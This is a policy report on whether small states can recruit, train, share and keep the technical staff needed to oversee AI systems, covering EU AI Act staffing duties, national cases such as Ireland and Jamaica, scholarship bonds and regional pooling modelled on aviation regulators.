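# Can small states build enough technical staff to oversee AI systems?

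## What AI oversight asks of a regulator, and what small states have

AI oversight is the work public authorities do to find out whether AI systems are safe, lawful and fit for their uses. It covers both the large general-purpose models that a few companies, mostly American and Chinese, sell worldwide and the narrower tools that banks, employers, hospitals and ministries buy. Lawyers and policy officials can do much of this work, but the rest requires technical staff, meaning public employees who can test an AI model or examine an AI system themselves.

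Overseeing AI is particularly hard for small countries because the work does not shrink with the population. A hiring tool takes as much work to examine in Malta as in Germany, but Malta has to find its examiner among fewer than 600,000 people, while Germany has more than 80 million to draw on. Governments and researchers have proposed three main ways to cope. A state can train its own people and try to keep them, often by paying for their studies in return for years of public service. It can share staff and findings with other countries. Or it can let private auditors examine the systems and check only the auditors itself. Which of these makes sense depends on how many people the work takes, how much more companies pay than ministries, and how many of the people a state trains stay.

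### Which states count as small

Small states are commonly defined by one of two population limits. The Commonwealth and the World Bank use 1.5 million, though the Commonwealth also counts a few more populous members, such as Jamaica, that resemble the smaller ones in other ways. It classes 33 of its 56 members as small. The Forum of Small States, an informal group that Singapore set up at the United Nations in 1992, admits countries of up to 10 million people, and its 108 members make up more than half of the UN.

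The higher line suits AI oversight better, because the lower one would leave out Ireland (about 5.4 million people) and Singapore (about 6 million), which both have to staff a full set of regulators from a modest pool of engineers. This report therefore defines a small state as a country of fewer than 10 million people, and so with a small public service. The drawback of such a wide definition is that it groups Austria, with over 9 million people, with Tuvalu, which has about 10,000. In countries with fewer than about 1.5 million people, the whole country's capacity to test an AI system may depend on one or two people, and it disappears when they take another job.

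### Four different jobs

"Oversight" covers at least four jobs, and a person who is good at one of them may be of little use in another.

Evaluating frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models available at a given time, is the job that gets the most attention. Evaluators run tests to find out what a model can do and how it behaves. To test whether a model can break into a computer network, for example, they build a practice network, write software that lets the model type commands into it, run the attempt many times, and read the transcripts to see whether a failure came from the model or from a fault in their set-up. This takes software engineers with recent experience of such models and a specialist in the danger being tested, such as a security researcher for hacking or a virologist for questions about pathogens. Computing power is a smaller obstacle, because the company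 usually runs the model on its own machines and charges the evaluator for usage. Evaluators need servers only for models whose weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) are public, and they can rent them. Access is harder to get. The most informative tests use a model before its release and with its safeguards switched off. Companies grant that as a favour or because a government they cannot ignore has asked, and a country of 3 million people has little to bargain with.

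Auditing a deployed system is different work. The auditor checks the system, its documents and its operator's practices against a set of requirements. The typical subject is a credit-scoring or hiring tool. The auditor needs statistics, some skill in handling messy data, and a good knowledge of the sector and its law. An ordinary workstation is often enough, because the data are mostly tables of past decisions. If a hiring tool passes 30 of 100 men and 18 of 100 women on to interview, the women's rate is 0.6 of the men's, well below the 0.8 that American employment regulators have used since 1978 as a rough sign of discrimination. But even if the tool treated both groups alike, a gap that large would turn up by chance roughly one time in twenty. With 50 men and 50 women and the same percentages, it would turn up about one time in six. Small states cannot solve this problem by hiring more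 staff, because fewer people pass through any given tool and the national records therefore support weaker conclusions. The auditor also needs access to those records, to information on who belongs to which group, and sometimes to the vendor's training data and source code, which may be held on another continent.

Judging someone else's evaluation needs almost no computing power, so on paper it is the obvious specialism for a country with few engineers. Regulators call it reliance when one of them uses another's assessment in place of its own, and it works only if the regulator relying on the assessment has staff who can judge it. For example, a company might report that a model failed a dangerous task in all of 20 attempts, but a model that succeeds one time in ten would still fail 20 times in a row in about one case out of eight. A competent reader would notice this and also ask whether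 the testers tried hard to get the model to succeed, whether the test questions had leaked into its training data, and whether the version they tested is the one now on sale. Answering these questions requires the transcripts and test items, usually under a promise of confidentiality. People mostly learn to spot a bad evaluation by running some themselves, so a state that only reads other people's reports gives its staff little chance to learn.

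Handling incidents is the hardest of these tasks to do part-time. If a chatbot in a hospital gives dangerous advice, or a system that controls a water supply malfunctions, someone has to work out from logs what happened, decide whether to order the operator to switch the system off, and warn other users. The skills are close to those of a cybersecurity response team. Above all, the regulator needs someone available all year, including during holidays, with the legal power to get the logs.

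### A legal duty to have the staff

European Union law requires member states to have such people. The EU AI Act, a 2024 regulation that applies directly in all 27 member states, sorts AI systems by risk and places most of its obligations on "high-risk" ones, including tools for hiring, credit scoring, education and border control. Each member state must name national competent authorities, the bodies that enforce the Act on its territory. *Enforcement of the AI Act* (Marcelin, 2026), written for the European Parliament's research service, describes two types. A market surveillance authority checks systems once they are on sale, and can demand documents, evaluate systems and impose fines. A notifying authority approves the outside bodies that assess certain high-risk systems before sale. The European Commission oversees general-purpose models, so no member state has to evaluate frontier models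 on its own.

Article 70(3) requires the authorities to have adequate technical, financial and human resources. In particular, they must have "a sufficient number of personnel permanently available", as quoted in *Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Bill 2026* (Lynch and Davis, 2026), a paper for the Irish parliament. Together, these staff must understand AI technologies, data and computing, data protection, cybersecurity, fundamental rights, health and safety risks, and the relevant standards and law. The Act sets no minimum number of staff, nor any ratio to population or to systems on the market, but its deadlines suggest what "permanently available" means. Under the 2024 text, the provider of a high-risk system has 15 days to report a serious incident, 10 if someone has died and two if the incident seriously disrupts critical infrastructure. The authority must then take measures within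 seven days of receiving the report, so it cannot rely on a single specialist, who will sometimes be on leave.

Most member states missed the 2 August 2025 deadline for naming their authorities. In March 2026, by Marcelin's count, the Commission's list of national contact points had eight entries out of a possible 27. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on the risks of AI, keeps a fuller country-by-country tracker. As of its last update on 17 June 2026, nine states had designated both types of authority, twelve had got part of the way with a draft law, an announcement or a single authority, and six had designated none.

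| EU member states | Both types designated | Part of the way | None designated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 10 million people (15 states) | 8 | 3 | 4 |
| Over 10 million people (12 states) | 1 | 9 | 2 |

Italy is the only large member in the first column. The small ones are Cyprus, Denmark, Finland, Hungary, Ireland, Lithuania, Malta and Slovenia. Germany, France and Poland were still taking bills through parliament. Among the four members with fewer than 1.5 million people, Cyprus and Malta had finished, Luxembourg had a draft law, and Estonia had not named anyone.

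The table measures legislation, and a compact government can legislate quickly for staff it does not have, so it does not show that small states are better equipped. Cyprus finished by giving every role to its Commissioner of Communications. Spain set up a dedicated AI supervision agency in 2023 but counts as unfinished because its notifying authority exists only in a draft law. Observers also disagree on what counts as having an authority. *Who Will Enforce the EU AI Act?* (Cabas Arráiz, 2026) describes a later mapping, which it dates to 1 September, of the EU and three neighbouring countries. The mapping lists 72 bodies but, like the table, does not count their staff. It identifies only Bulgaria and Iceland as cases where the arrangements remain undefined, and treats Austria, Belgium and Estonia as having one central authority, though the Institute had found no formal appointment in those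 three in June.

The slow start matters less than it might have, because the obligations for high-risk systems, which were to apply from 2 August 2026, have been postponed. A package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus on AI moves them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems such as hiring tools, and to 2 August 2028 for AI inside products that already fall under EU safety law. The European Parliament approved those dates on 16 June 2026. The member states had yet to formally adopt them when Lynch and Davis wrote a week later, and by the end of July the Irish government was planning further legislation to give effect to the amendments. Regulators have therefore gained about sixteen months to find people to audit stand-alone systems. The ban on certain practices, such as social scoring, has applied since February 2025.

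### Ireland

Ireland is an example of a small state that takes the duty seriously. In March 2025 the government chose a "distributed" model, which leaves AI oversight to the regulators that already supervise each sector. Two thirds of the countries in Cabas Arráiz's mapping did something similar. Ireland's official list has 15 competent authorities, including the Central Bank, the Data Protection Commission, the Health and Safety Authority, the Commission for Railway Regulation, the Workplace Relations Commission and the Marine Survey Office, as well as two government ministers and the Health Service Executive, which runs public hospitals. The Irish Times (2026) also reported 15 in August, though an official from the responsible department had said 13 in May.

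Existing regulators know their fields, as the Central Bank knows banks. But if each of the 15 authorities is to examine AI systems in its own field, even one specialist per authority means 15 hires, each working alone and without cover. The Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Act 2026, which the president signed on 21 July, creates an AI Office of Ireland to coordinate the authorities and give them access to a central pool of technical expertise. Lynch and Davis suggest that this may be how Ireland means to satisfy Article 70(3). Whether a pool in one building amounts to people "permanently available" to authorities elsewhere is legally unsettled and depends partly on the size of the pool.

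The official announcements give no staff numbers for Ireland's AI Office. Two releases from the Department of Enterprise, Tourism and Employment cover its leadership. *AI Office of Ireland established under the AI Regulation Bill 2026* (2026) introduces the first chief executive, Paul Byrne, who came from the Medical Council of Ireland, and *Minister Burke approves appointment of members to Oifig IS na hÉireann Board* (2026) introduces a board of seven. Three of the seven have worked in AI or data science, including an emeritus professor of computing, but the board's role is to govern the Office, not to test AI systems. The Oireachtas' *Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Act 2026* (2026) gives no number either. It has one section on staff and another on consultants and advisers. Under the first, as Lynch and Davis describe the bill, the Office may hire as many people as it thinks appropriate,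 provided one minister approves and a second consents. The nearest thing to a headcount is a remark by the departmental official Jean Carberry, who told a Dublin conference in May 2026 that a skeleton staff was in place, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *Box-tickers will find AI Office regime ‘challenging’* (2026).

Others had expected this gap. According to eolas Magazine's *Artificial intelligence report*, a parliamentary committee on AI concluded in December 2025 that the new office would need independence, resources and technical experts. At the May conference, Dale Sunderland of the Data Protection Commission asked for staff and technical expertise. His request carries weight because his commission has done more of this work than almost any other regulator in a small state. Over four years it had dealt with 180 AI products and services, and AI figured in a quarter of the matters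 before its supervision team. Even so, The Echo's *Data Protection Commission asked for extra €4m in funding for new hires* describes its struggle to compete with private employers for legal and technology staff. The commission asked for €32.4 million for 2025, about €4 million more than before, and received €29 million.

The Irish Act does address legal access. A provider that refuses an authority's request for the documentation, data or source code of a high-risk system commits an offence, punishable by a fine or up to six months in prison. The Office must also keep a register of serious incidents. The usefulness of these powers depends on having staff who can read source code and incident logs. Ireland is a favourable case because many of the largest American technology companies run their European business from Dublin, so the country has many engineers, and its regulators have long experience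 of dealing with such firms. A small state without those advantages would probably do worse under the same law.

### Jamaica

Most small states lie outside the EU and have no such law. Jamaica, for example, has about 2.8 million people. Its government set up a national AI task force in 2023, which recommended a national policy, but at the end of 2025 the country had no AI statute. It did have a Data Protection Act, in force since December 2023, and an Information Commissioner to enforce it. The act covers personal data, gives people some rights over automated decisions about them, and requires organisations to report data breaches. So if a lender in Kingston buys a credit-scoring tool from abroad, the commissioner can ask what the tool does with customers' data. But no authority is specifically responsible for checking whether the tool's scores are accurate or fair, or for receiving a report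 when it goes wrong. Where no body has these tasks by law, there are no dedicated technical posts to count.

Public officials in such countries still make decisions about AI. The United Nations Development Programme worked with eleven countries and territories for *Small States, Big Signals* (2026), whose central finding is that many of the most consequential decisions happen in procurement offices, vendor contracts and software updates, often without clear guidance. Even in a state with no AI law, a ministry that buys a system can write into the contract the access that a European regulator gets from statute: the logs, the test results, a right to audit and a duty to report failures. It still needs someone able to use that access. A ministry with one such person might get more from placing them in the procurement office than in a new regulator.

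### Bonds, completion and retention

States that cannot match private salaries often try to recruit people before they enter the job market. They usually use a bond, a contract in which the state pays for a student's education in return for a fixed period of public service. Many bonds allow a buy-out, a payment that releases the person from the remaining service. Health ministries run similar return-of-service programmes, paying for training or clearing debts in exchange for work in a given place or in public service.

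The completion rate is the share of funded people who serve the whole period they owe. If a ministry funds 20 students who each owe six years of service, and 15 of them serve all six, the rate is 75 percent. The rate depends a good deal on how much people must pay to buy out their contracts.

The retention rate is the share of people who are still in the service at a stated time after the owed period ends. If five of the 20 who started are still there five years later, five-year retention is 25 percent. Some studies divide by the 15 who finished instead, which gives 33 percent.

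## The case for a small state training its own auditors

Most countries use AI models built by companies in other countries. *Global AI Governance—Part 1* (Hacker, Krishnan and Mauer, 2024) calls these countries deployer states. A developer trains a general-purpose model, and a deployer adapts it to a particular job, as a bank does when it builds a loan assistant on a model it has bought. The paper counts perhaps two to four genuine developer states, led by the United States and China. Nearly every small state is a deployer state, and the case for training national auditors starts with the useful work such a state can do without being able to test frontier models.

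### Regulating the firms that use AI

International law lets a state write rules for foreign companies that sell into its market, as the EU does, but to enforce them the state needs a person to summon or an asset to seize. If a Californian company ignores a fine from a Jamaican regulator, there may be no office or bank account in Kingston for the regulator to act against. But a Kingston lender that uses the company's model has both. The regulator can order the lender to show how the model scores applicants, and to stop using it if the lender cannot get the answer from its supplier. Under EU law, a deployer can also take on a provider's heavier duties, for example by putting its own name on a high-risk system or significantly modifying it.

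*Global AI Governance—Part 2* argues that this work is also easier to staff. Many modest firms are likely to build AI applications, while only a few very large ones build models, so deployer states "may have to compete less with a few big, well-paying companies" for technical people. Firms that obey the rules will also want their rivals to obey them, and some will sue those that don't, which leaves the regulator with less to do.

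This forecast depends on a competitive market of companies deploying AI. A country of 300,000 people may have three banks and one electricity company, and the government may be the largest buyer of AI. Ireland's Data Protection Commission has struggled to compete with private employers for staff, but Dublin hosts large technology firms that most small states lack, so Jamaica and Malta may not face the same difficulty.

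Governments already regulate mostly in this way. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) catalogues the rules of twenty jurisdictions that host no developer of frontier models. Outside the EU, none of them legally requires developers to evaluate their models. Existing duties fall mainly on deployers, purchasers, online platforms and firms that a regulator already supervises. Of the 144 public bodies involved, 113 existed before they were asked to deal with AI. Only Singapore and Switzerland are clearly below the ten-million line, so this is mainly evidence about larger countries, but the reason the approach works does not depend on size. A central bank has a list of its banks, a routine way of questioning them and the power to withdraw a licence. In the United Arab Emirates, the central bank's 2026 guidance on AI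 is formally soft law, yet a bank that ignored it would risk its licence.

However, a sector regulator can act only on the firms it already supervises, and its existing reporting rules were written for other kinds of accidents. If an AI system gives thousands of people bad advice without leaking personal data or interrupting a service, perhaps nobody has to report it.

The mapping also suggests that a small state should put the auditors it trains in existing regulators. Of the 31 bodies that governments created specifically for AI, only four have enforcement powers, and one of those four exists only in a Kenyan bill. Older regulators have the powers but often lack people who can examine a model. In addition, 56 percent of the 127 prohibitions that Schwab and colleagues recorded do not mention how anyone would detect a breach. One auditor inside a central bank could therefore achieve more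 than the same person in a new AI institute with no power to demand documents.

Such an auditor does not have to be a machine-learning researcher. According to *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026), agencies need people who can buy and test a system before use, monitor it afterwards, and decide when to change or retire it. The paper counts lawyers, auditors and specialists in the relevant field, as well as engineers, among the talent a state needs. A bank supervisor with a year or two of statistics nearly fits this description.

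In *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, Leicht reaches a similar division of labour on political grounds. He argues that attempts to steer American AI development from abroad are failing and will get harder, because the US government now watches for them, and that middle powers should prepare for the effects of AI at home. If he is right about countries as influential as France or Japan, his argument applies even more strongly to Barbados.

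This approach does not work for some harms. Whether a model can produce sexual images of children depends on its training data and safety training, which no local deployer controls. Hacker and colleagues accept this and propose that deployer states work together in the international bodies that write technical standards, where each national member usually has one vote. A small state can use that vote well only if it sends someone who can follow the discussion, which is another reason to have technical staff.

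### Trusting tests done abroad

A small state could leave the testing of models to larger countries and concentrate on local use. Medicines regulators have relied on foreign regulators in this way for years. Under guidance from the World Health Organization (WHO, 2020), the relying authority remains "independent, responsible and accountable" for its own decisions. WHO's *Good reliance practices in the regulation of medical products* (2021) advises regulators to use their own staff for work that nobody abroad can do for them, such as monitoring products already on the market and inspecting local manufacturers and distributors. The equivalent for AI would be to accept a British test of a model and have local staff check how a hospital in Port of Spain uses it.

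A small state that relies on a British test still needs someone who can judge it. Suppose one foreign institute reports that a model refuses 99 percent of dangerous requests and another reports 80 percent. The first may have tested the product with its filters on while the second tested the model without them, or the second may have included requests in languages other than English. A technical reader can find the cause in an afternoon if the methods are published. A ministry without technical staff can only choose the institute it prefers, and it is still responsible for the decision.

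The ability at stake is that of an "intelligent customer", the nuclear industry's term for an organisation that can specify what it needs and then judge whether a supplier has delivered it. According to an article in the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International, a regulator needs enough competent staff to be independent of undue influence. Nuclear regulators oversee a few plants for decades, so their staffing levels are a poor guide for AI, but the reason for having the staff also applies to AI.

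A paper on policing, *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (2026), recommends a single central body to evaluate general-purpose AI, because the necessary skill is too scarce to reproduce in every police force. It also acknowledges the risk that this body becomes the only one able to check its own evaluations. The same risk exists between countries if only two or three governments can test models. Technical staff in other governments who can assess the results would reduce it, provided the skill is not too scarce for those governments to have such staff.

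Taking part in tests led by other countries does not solve the problem either. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) examines a 2025 exercise in which several countries' AI safety institutes jointly tested AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools. Kenyan researchers built new test tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation, prepared data in Kiswahili and helped analyse the cybersecurity results. Singapore and the United Kingdom led the work, and the published record does not show Kenya running any model, so it is unclear whether Kenya could repeat the test alone.

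Kenya has more than 50 million people, so population does not explain its position. Adan and colleagues also studied twelve African evaluation projects. Where local researchers controlled the design of a test but not the computing power, funding and model access it needed, they never achieved more than partial independence. This finding supports having people who can run tests, but it also suggests that training them is only part of the cost. Singapore shows that a small state can lead a testing exercise if it also pays the other costs.

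### Deciding quickly

Small governments have fewer people to consult. Deasey-Weinstein leads the AI strand of the national digital strategy in the Cayman Islands, a British territory of 89,000 people. She considered a separate AI regulator illogical at that scale, so the plan is to equip the existing financial regulator and ombudsman to handle AI. "In Cayman, we can get every relevant decision-maker in one room," she writes in *When the framework doesn't fit*, and the government can try out an approach and revise it within months. She contrasts this with the EU, which set aside roughly €1 billion to implement the AI Act and still fell behind schedule.

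She is describing her own programme, and she names no completed pilot and reports no results. Her account is also about making decisions, which takes a different ability from examining a system. For training, the advantage of one room would be practical, because the people in it could agree that a returning graduate will work for both bodies. A large government might need a year to negotiate that.

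UNDP reported in September 2026 that several institutions in Trinidad and Tobago, which has about 1.4 million people, share the oversight of AI and have trouble coordinating it, so a small population does not guarantee that oversight is concentrated in one place. UNDP says that problems appear sooner in small states and are harder to absorb, but it does not claim that these states move faster. The officials and others it consulted in Trinidad and Tobago saw public procurement as a way to control AI before any law exists, because a ministry can ask hard questions before it signs a contract. UNDP adds that accountability is much harder to build in once a system has become part of how a government makes decisions.

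The government already has AI systems to audit. Trinidad and Tobago Newsday's *Could AI be Trinidad and Tobago’s new 'oil and gas' frontier?* (2025) mentions Anansi, a national digital assistant that runs on AI. One technical employee could write 300 questions that citizens might ask, some in standard English and some in Trinidadian Creole, put them to the assistant and count the wrong answers. This would require neither source code nor the vendor's permission, and the results would be useful when the contract came up for renewal. But a student who leaves now for a master's degree will be back in two years, after the ministry has signed several more contracts, so a government that trains auditors this way also needs short courses for its current officials.

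### What ten auditors would cost

A team of ten is cheap to educate. Suppose a government funds 50 students to study abroad each year. If it reserves two of those scholarships for AI auditing, it will have funded ten auditors after five years, using 4 percent of its scholarships. At an assumed $100,000 per degree, they would cost $1 million. Some small states are already training technical people in far larger numbers. Singapore's national strategy aims for 15,000 AI practitioners by 2028, according to Prabhakar and colleagues. Estonia has about the same population as Trinidad and Tobago. Its programme includes a master's degree in data science and AI, more doctoral scholarships, and training each year for a tenth of all public employees, according to the *AI Playbook for Small States* (2024), which Singapore's digital regulator, IMDA, compiled with Rwanda.

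The calculation covers the cost of study but not the salaries that follow, which cost more over a career. It also assumes that graduates come back and stay. The best guide to whether they would is the record of bonded scholars in Singapore and Malaysia. Finally, it assumes 50 scholarships a year, which is more than Tuvalu could fill.

### Too few people, with too many jobs

Small states report a shortage of skilled people. When Singapore asked members of the Forum of Small States what held them back on AI, their answers fell into four groups, one of which was expertise and talent. The Caribbean Telecommunications Union (CTU, 2025) warns in a draft report of a professional "brain drain" from its region.

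A small state can have few technical graduates to recruit. A country of 100,000 people has roughly 1,250 people in each year of age. If a third of them go to university and 3 percent of those study computing or mathematics, about twelve people a year graduate with skills a regulator might want. Banks, telephone companies and foreign employers also want to hire these graduates.

Supporters of national training can reply that regulators should recruit auditors from the bank examiners, statisticians and hospital engineers whom the state already employs. This works for auditing a credit-scoring tool but less well for the hardest jobs. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) points out that most governments struggle to build and keep enough expertise to audit frontier developers. But a small state that follows the deployment argument has already given up on auditing those developers.

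Trained auditors will usually have other duties. In a very small administration, the engineer at the data protection office may also look after its website and network security. An audit can need several uninterrupted weeks, but a network failure will take priority. Combining related jobs has some benefit, since a bank's supervisor understands its lending model better than an outsider would. Other combinations create conflicts of interest. An official who helped a ministry choose a vendor should not audit that vendor's system a year later, but in a country with five qualified people there may be nobody else to ask.

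Dependence on one or two specialists, who may resign, is a harder problem to solve. Good records and a second person trained in each task help, but the second person can also leave. A better solution is to treat training as a permanent expense and send two people every year, even when the team is full. *Bastian* (2026), in The Tribune, reports a related warning from Sebastian Bastian, the Bahamian minister for innovation, who said in September 2026 that access to new technology means little without the capacity to use and sustain it. A country of a million people can probably afford to train two people a year. In a country of 10,000, having two trained auditors would be a remarkable achievement, and if both resigned in the same year, it would have none.

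## The case for sharing staff across borders

If six countries each employ two auditors, two resignations can leave one country with none, whereas a shared team of twelve would still have ten. A team of twelve can also include specialists whom no country of 100,000 people could keep busy on its own, such as someone who knows hospital software and someone who can investigate a computer break-in.

Mohamed Shareef takes this argument furthest in *The real test of AI governance isn't in Brussels*. He was chief information officer at the Maldives' national technology centre and later a minister of state. He writes that no island nation of a few hundred thousand people "will ever audit a frontier ...". He wants regional technical bodies to do the audits, working through the Caribbean Community (CARICOM), the Pacific Islands Forum and the Indian Ocean Commission. The same groups would bargain with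 vendors and share computing infrastructure.

In *The Amplified Sovereignty Paradox*, a presentation to the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN's telecommunications agency, Shareef (2026) estimates that many small island regulators have between one and five specialist staff. He reviewed 14 national strategies and consulted practitioners in the Maldives, Tonga and Papua New Guinea. This is decent evidence of a shortage, but it does not test whether sharing staff across borders would help, and his article does not estimate the headcount or budget of a regional body.

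Even a pooled region can be small. Without Haiti, CARICOM's full members have about seven million people, so a Caribbean body would have far less money than Singapore and a population not much larger to recruit from. It would probably struggle to test frontier models, but small states have more need to check how local organisations use these models than to test them.

Joint work is more promising for products that several islands buy. Shareef points out that a small state shopping for a national identity system may find only two credible vendors, and that its contract is negligible to either. A vendor can ignore one such customer more easily than ten that insist on the same terms. He proposes, for example, that vendors give at least 30 days' notice, with fairness tests, before changing a model in a way that affects who qualifies for a service. A regional team could run those tests once on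 behalf of all the governments that use the product, adding local data where the populations differ.

### Three ways to share

Governments can share oversight by creating a joint regulator, keeping a shared pool of experts on call, or relying on each other's assessments. These arrangements differ mainly in who makes the final decision, which affects the staff each country still needs.

A joint regulator is one authority that serves several countries. The governments sign a treaty, and each passes a law giving the authority power on its territory. An inspector from the regional office can then demand a lender's logs in Grenada as a national official would. Each member still needs an official to sit on the governing council, forward complaints and explain the authority's findings to ministers. The ministries that buy AI also need to know which systems they run, because no regional office can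 keep track of that. A country might manage with one or two people, who would not need to know how to test a model.

Each country keeps its own regulator and legal powers but borrows technical experts from a shared pool. The regulator describes the problem, obtains the records, agrees confidentiality terms and receives the experts' report, then decides what to do. Six experts working 40 weeks a year each could finish 48 five-week audits, or nearly five for each of ten member states. Each regulator still needs at least one technical employee who can define the question and judge the answer, and a lawyer who can defend the decision in court. It also needs its own staff on call for incidents. If a hospital chatbot used in ten countries fails, one investigation may find the fault for all of them, but each regulator has to decide that week whether to switch it off.

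Reliance involves sharing results instead of people. As with medicines, the relying regulator still needs staff who can understand the technical findings and monitor the product after it arrives. It also needs access to those findings. In November 2026, nine governments, four of them in countries with fewer than 10 million people, signed an agreement to share them. The Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) commits the signatories to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a public repository of them. A regulator in Suva could use that repository without signing the declaration. However, results on hacking or biological weapons are the most likely to count as sensitive, so the repository may contain the least information on the most serious dangers.

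Governments can also share materials. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) describes how Costa Rica, with about five million people, developed an AI toolkit to share knowledge with its Central American and Caribbean neighbours. Sharing a toolkit costs little, but it helps only offices that have someone to apply it.

### Air safety in the Eastern Caribbean

The closest precedent for a joint regulator comes from aviation. Six independent states (Antigua and Barbuda, Dominica, Grenada, St Kitts and Nevis, St Lucia, and St Vincent and the Grenadines) have about 600,000 people between them. Under a 2003 agreement, they share one regulator, the Eastern Caribbean Civil Aviation Authority, based in Antigua. Ministers from the member states oversee it.

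Air safety needs several kinds of inspector, covering airline crew training and scheduling, aircraft maintenance, pilots' licences, airports and air traffic services. Six separate authorities would each need the full set, even though some of the islands have hardly any airlines to inspect, while the joint authority needs only one set, large enough to cover absences. It also relies on the authorities of the manufacturing countries to approve aircraft designs. A joint AI regulator could likewise accept foreign tests of a model and send its own staff to the banks and hospitals that use it.

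Sharing a regulator protects a country against the resignation of its only inspector, but exposes it to any failure of the common office. Six Eastern Caribbean states shared an aviation regulator, so all six lost their higher safety rating at once in May 2020, when the US Federal Aviation Administration lowered the regulator's rating. The agency gives foreign authorities one of two ratings, based on whether they meet international safety standards. An authority can get the lower one because it lacks technical expertise, trained staff or proper inspection procedures. The lower rating does not mean that a country's airlines are unsafe, but it stops them from opening new routes to the United States.

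The Pacific Aviation Safety Office, based in Vanuatu, sends shared inspectors to Pacific island states, whose own authorities keep the power to issue and withdraw certificates. The office struggled to cover its costs with the fees members paid for inspections, and the World Bank financed a reform project in the 2010s. A regional AI body that charges by the audit could have the same problem, since governments short of money will order fewer audits.

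Aviation has three advantages that AI lacks. International standards specify what inspectors should check, aircraft change slowly enough for inspectors' training to stay current, and the American ratings give governments a commercial reason to pay for inspectors. No foreign authority rates a country's supervision of AI, so a finance minister who cuts the contribution to a regional AI body may see no consequence until something goes wrong.

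### How the EU divides the work

The EU has the most developed system for sharing AI oversight, and it uses all three designs. Its nearest equivalent to a joint regulator is the European Commission's AI Office, which alone enforces the rules on general-purpose models. Amendments adopted in the summer of 2026 also gave the office oversight of two categories of AI systems. The first is systems whose maker, or another company in the same group, also built the underlying model. The second is AI that forms part of a very large online platform or search engine, meaning one with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. ChatGPT falls into both categories, because OpenAI built the model and the Commission has designated the product a very large search engine (Uuk 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*).

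| What needs supervising | Who supervises it |
|---|---|
| General-purpose AI models | AI Office |
| Systems built on the same company's own model | AI Office, since the 2026 amendments |
| AI in very large platforms and search engines | AI Office, since the 2026 amendments |
| Systems built on another company's model | National authorities |
| AI in regulated products, critical infrastructure and the courts, and systems supplied by banks, police and border agencies | National authorities, even if the supplier also built the model |
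| Employers, hospitals and ministries that use someone else's system | National authorities |

The last three rows leave out AI that is part of a very large platform, which goes to Brussels in any case.

Suppose a recruitment agency in Malta uses a screening tool that an American company built on its own model. The AI Office supervises the company, and the Maltese authority supervises the agency. If Maltese officials suspect that the company is breaking the law, they can no longer pursue it under the AI Act on their own. Instead, they send the AI Office a request that names the company, describes the facts and gives sufficient reasons for suspicion. The AI Office has up to four months to say whether it will act, and any case begins only after that. A ministry without technical staff would find it hard to write a convincing request, so Malta still needs an auditor even though supervision of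 the company has moved to Brussels.

Under the new division of responsibilities, a company also reports serious incidents to the AI Office, which must promptly inform the authority of the country where the company or its legal representative is based. For many American firms that is Ireland. The provision does not require the AI Office to inform the country where the harm happened, so if an accident occurred in a Maltese hospital, Malta's authority might have to rely on the hospital to report it.

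Staff can move in both directions between the EU's AI Office and national authorities. The Office can ask a national authority to carry out an inspection for it, and can appoint national experts if their authorities agree. The national authority has to assist when an investigation involves a public body's data. Member states may also set up a joint regulatory sandbox, a supervised setting where companies try out new systems before sale. Each country needs access to a sandbox by 2 August 2027, and sharing one would spare a small state from staffing its own.

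The EU pools experts through its scientific panel. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) limits the panel to 60 experts, who serve renewable two-year terms in a personal capacity and may not work for AI providers. Each EU country gets one to three places if it has qualified applicants, as do Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway, so Luxembourg can have as many members as Germany. The Commission took almost a year to fill the panel. It opened the call in June 2025 and appointed all 60 members on 1 June 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026).

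A national authority that wants help sends a request stating its purpose to the panel's secretariat, which the AI Office runs with the Commission's research centre. The Commission can then assign a lead expert and two contributors, after checking their availability and conflicts of interest. The country may have to pay them at the Commission's own rate, which is probably cheaper than a permanent salary. However, the panel's main job is to advise the AI Office on general-purpose models. It has only 60 experts for 30 countries, or two per country, and they are not on call for emergencies.

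The EU's single market rules make member states rely on one another's checks. When an approved body in one member state certifies a high-risk AI system, the certificate is valid in the others. If one national authority restricts a dangerous system and neither the Commission nor another country objects within three months, the other states must act against it too. Estonia can benefit from a Dutch investigation, but Dutch investigators will not examine a system used only in Estonia.

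The amendments left unchanged the duty in Article 70(3) to keep enough qualified staff permanently available. They moved some of the hardest and most prominent cases to an office whose AI safety unit had only about 40 people, by Uuk's account, and left member states to oversee the many local organisations that use AI.

### What a small state gives up

A government that hands a task to a regional body loses some control over it. Under the amended EU law, Malta cannot open its own AI Act case against a company that the AI Office supervises, even if Malta considers the matter urgent. Shareef would reply that states without auditors have already lost control in practice, since they have the right to govern but lack the means. That argument is persuasive for a regulator with one technical employee but less so for Ireland or Singapore. A treaty could also reduce this loss by letting members suspend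 a system on their own territory until the joint body reports, and by giving the body a deadline for answering their requests. The EU's four-month limit is a weak version of such a deadline.

Regional bodies also compete with their members for experts. A Maltese engineer who learns to audit AI systems is likely to be recruited by Brussels, which pays more. The amendments let the AI Office borrow national staff only with their employer's consent, but an engineer can resign and apply for a job there without it. The loss matters less if the engineer would otherwise have joined a bank in London, because the region keeps the skill. Nobody has measured whether AI auditors who join regional bodies would more often have stayed in their national posts or left the region. A regional body could reduce the damage by leaving its staff in their own countries and assembling teams for each audit, or by hiring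 them for fixed terms with a guaranteed post at home.

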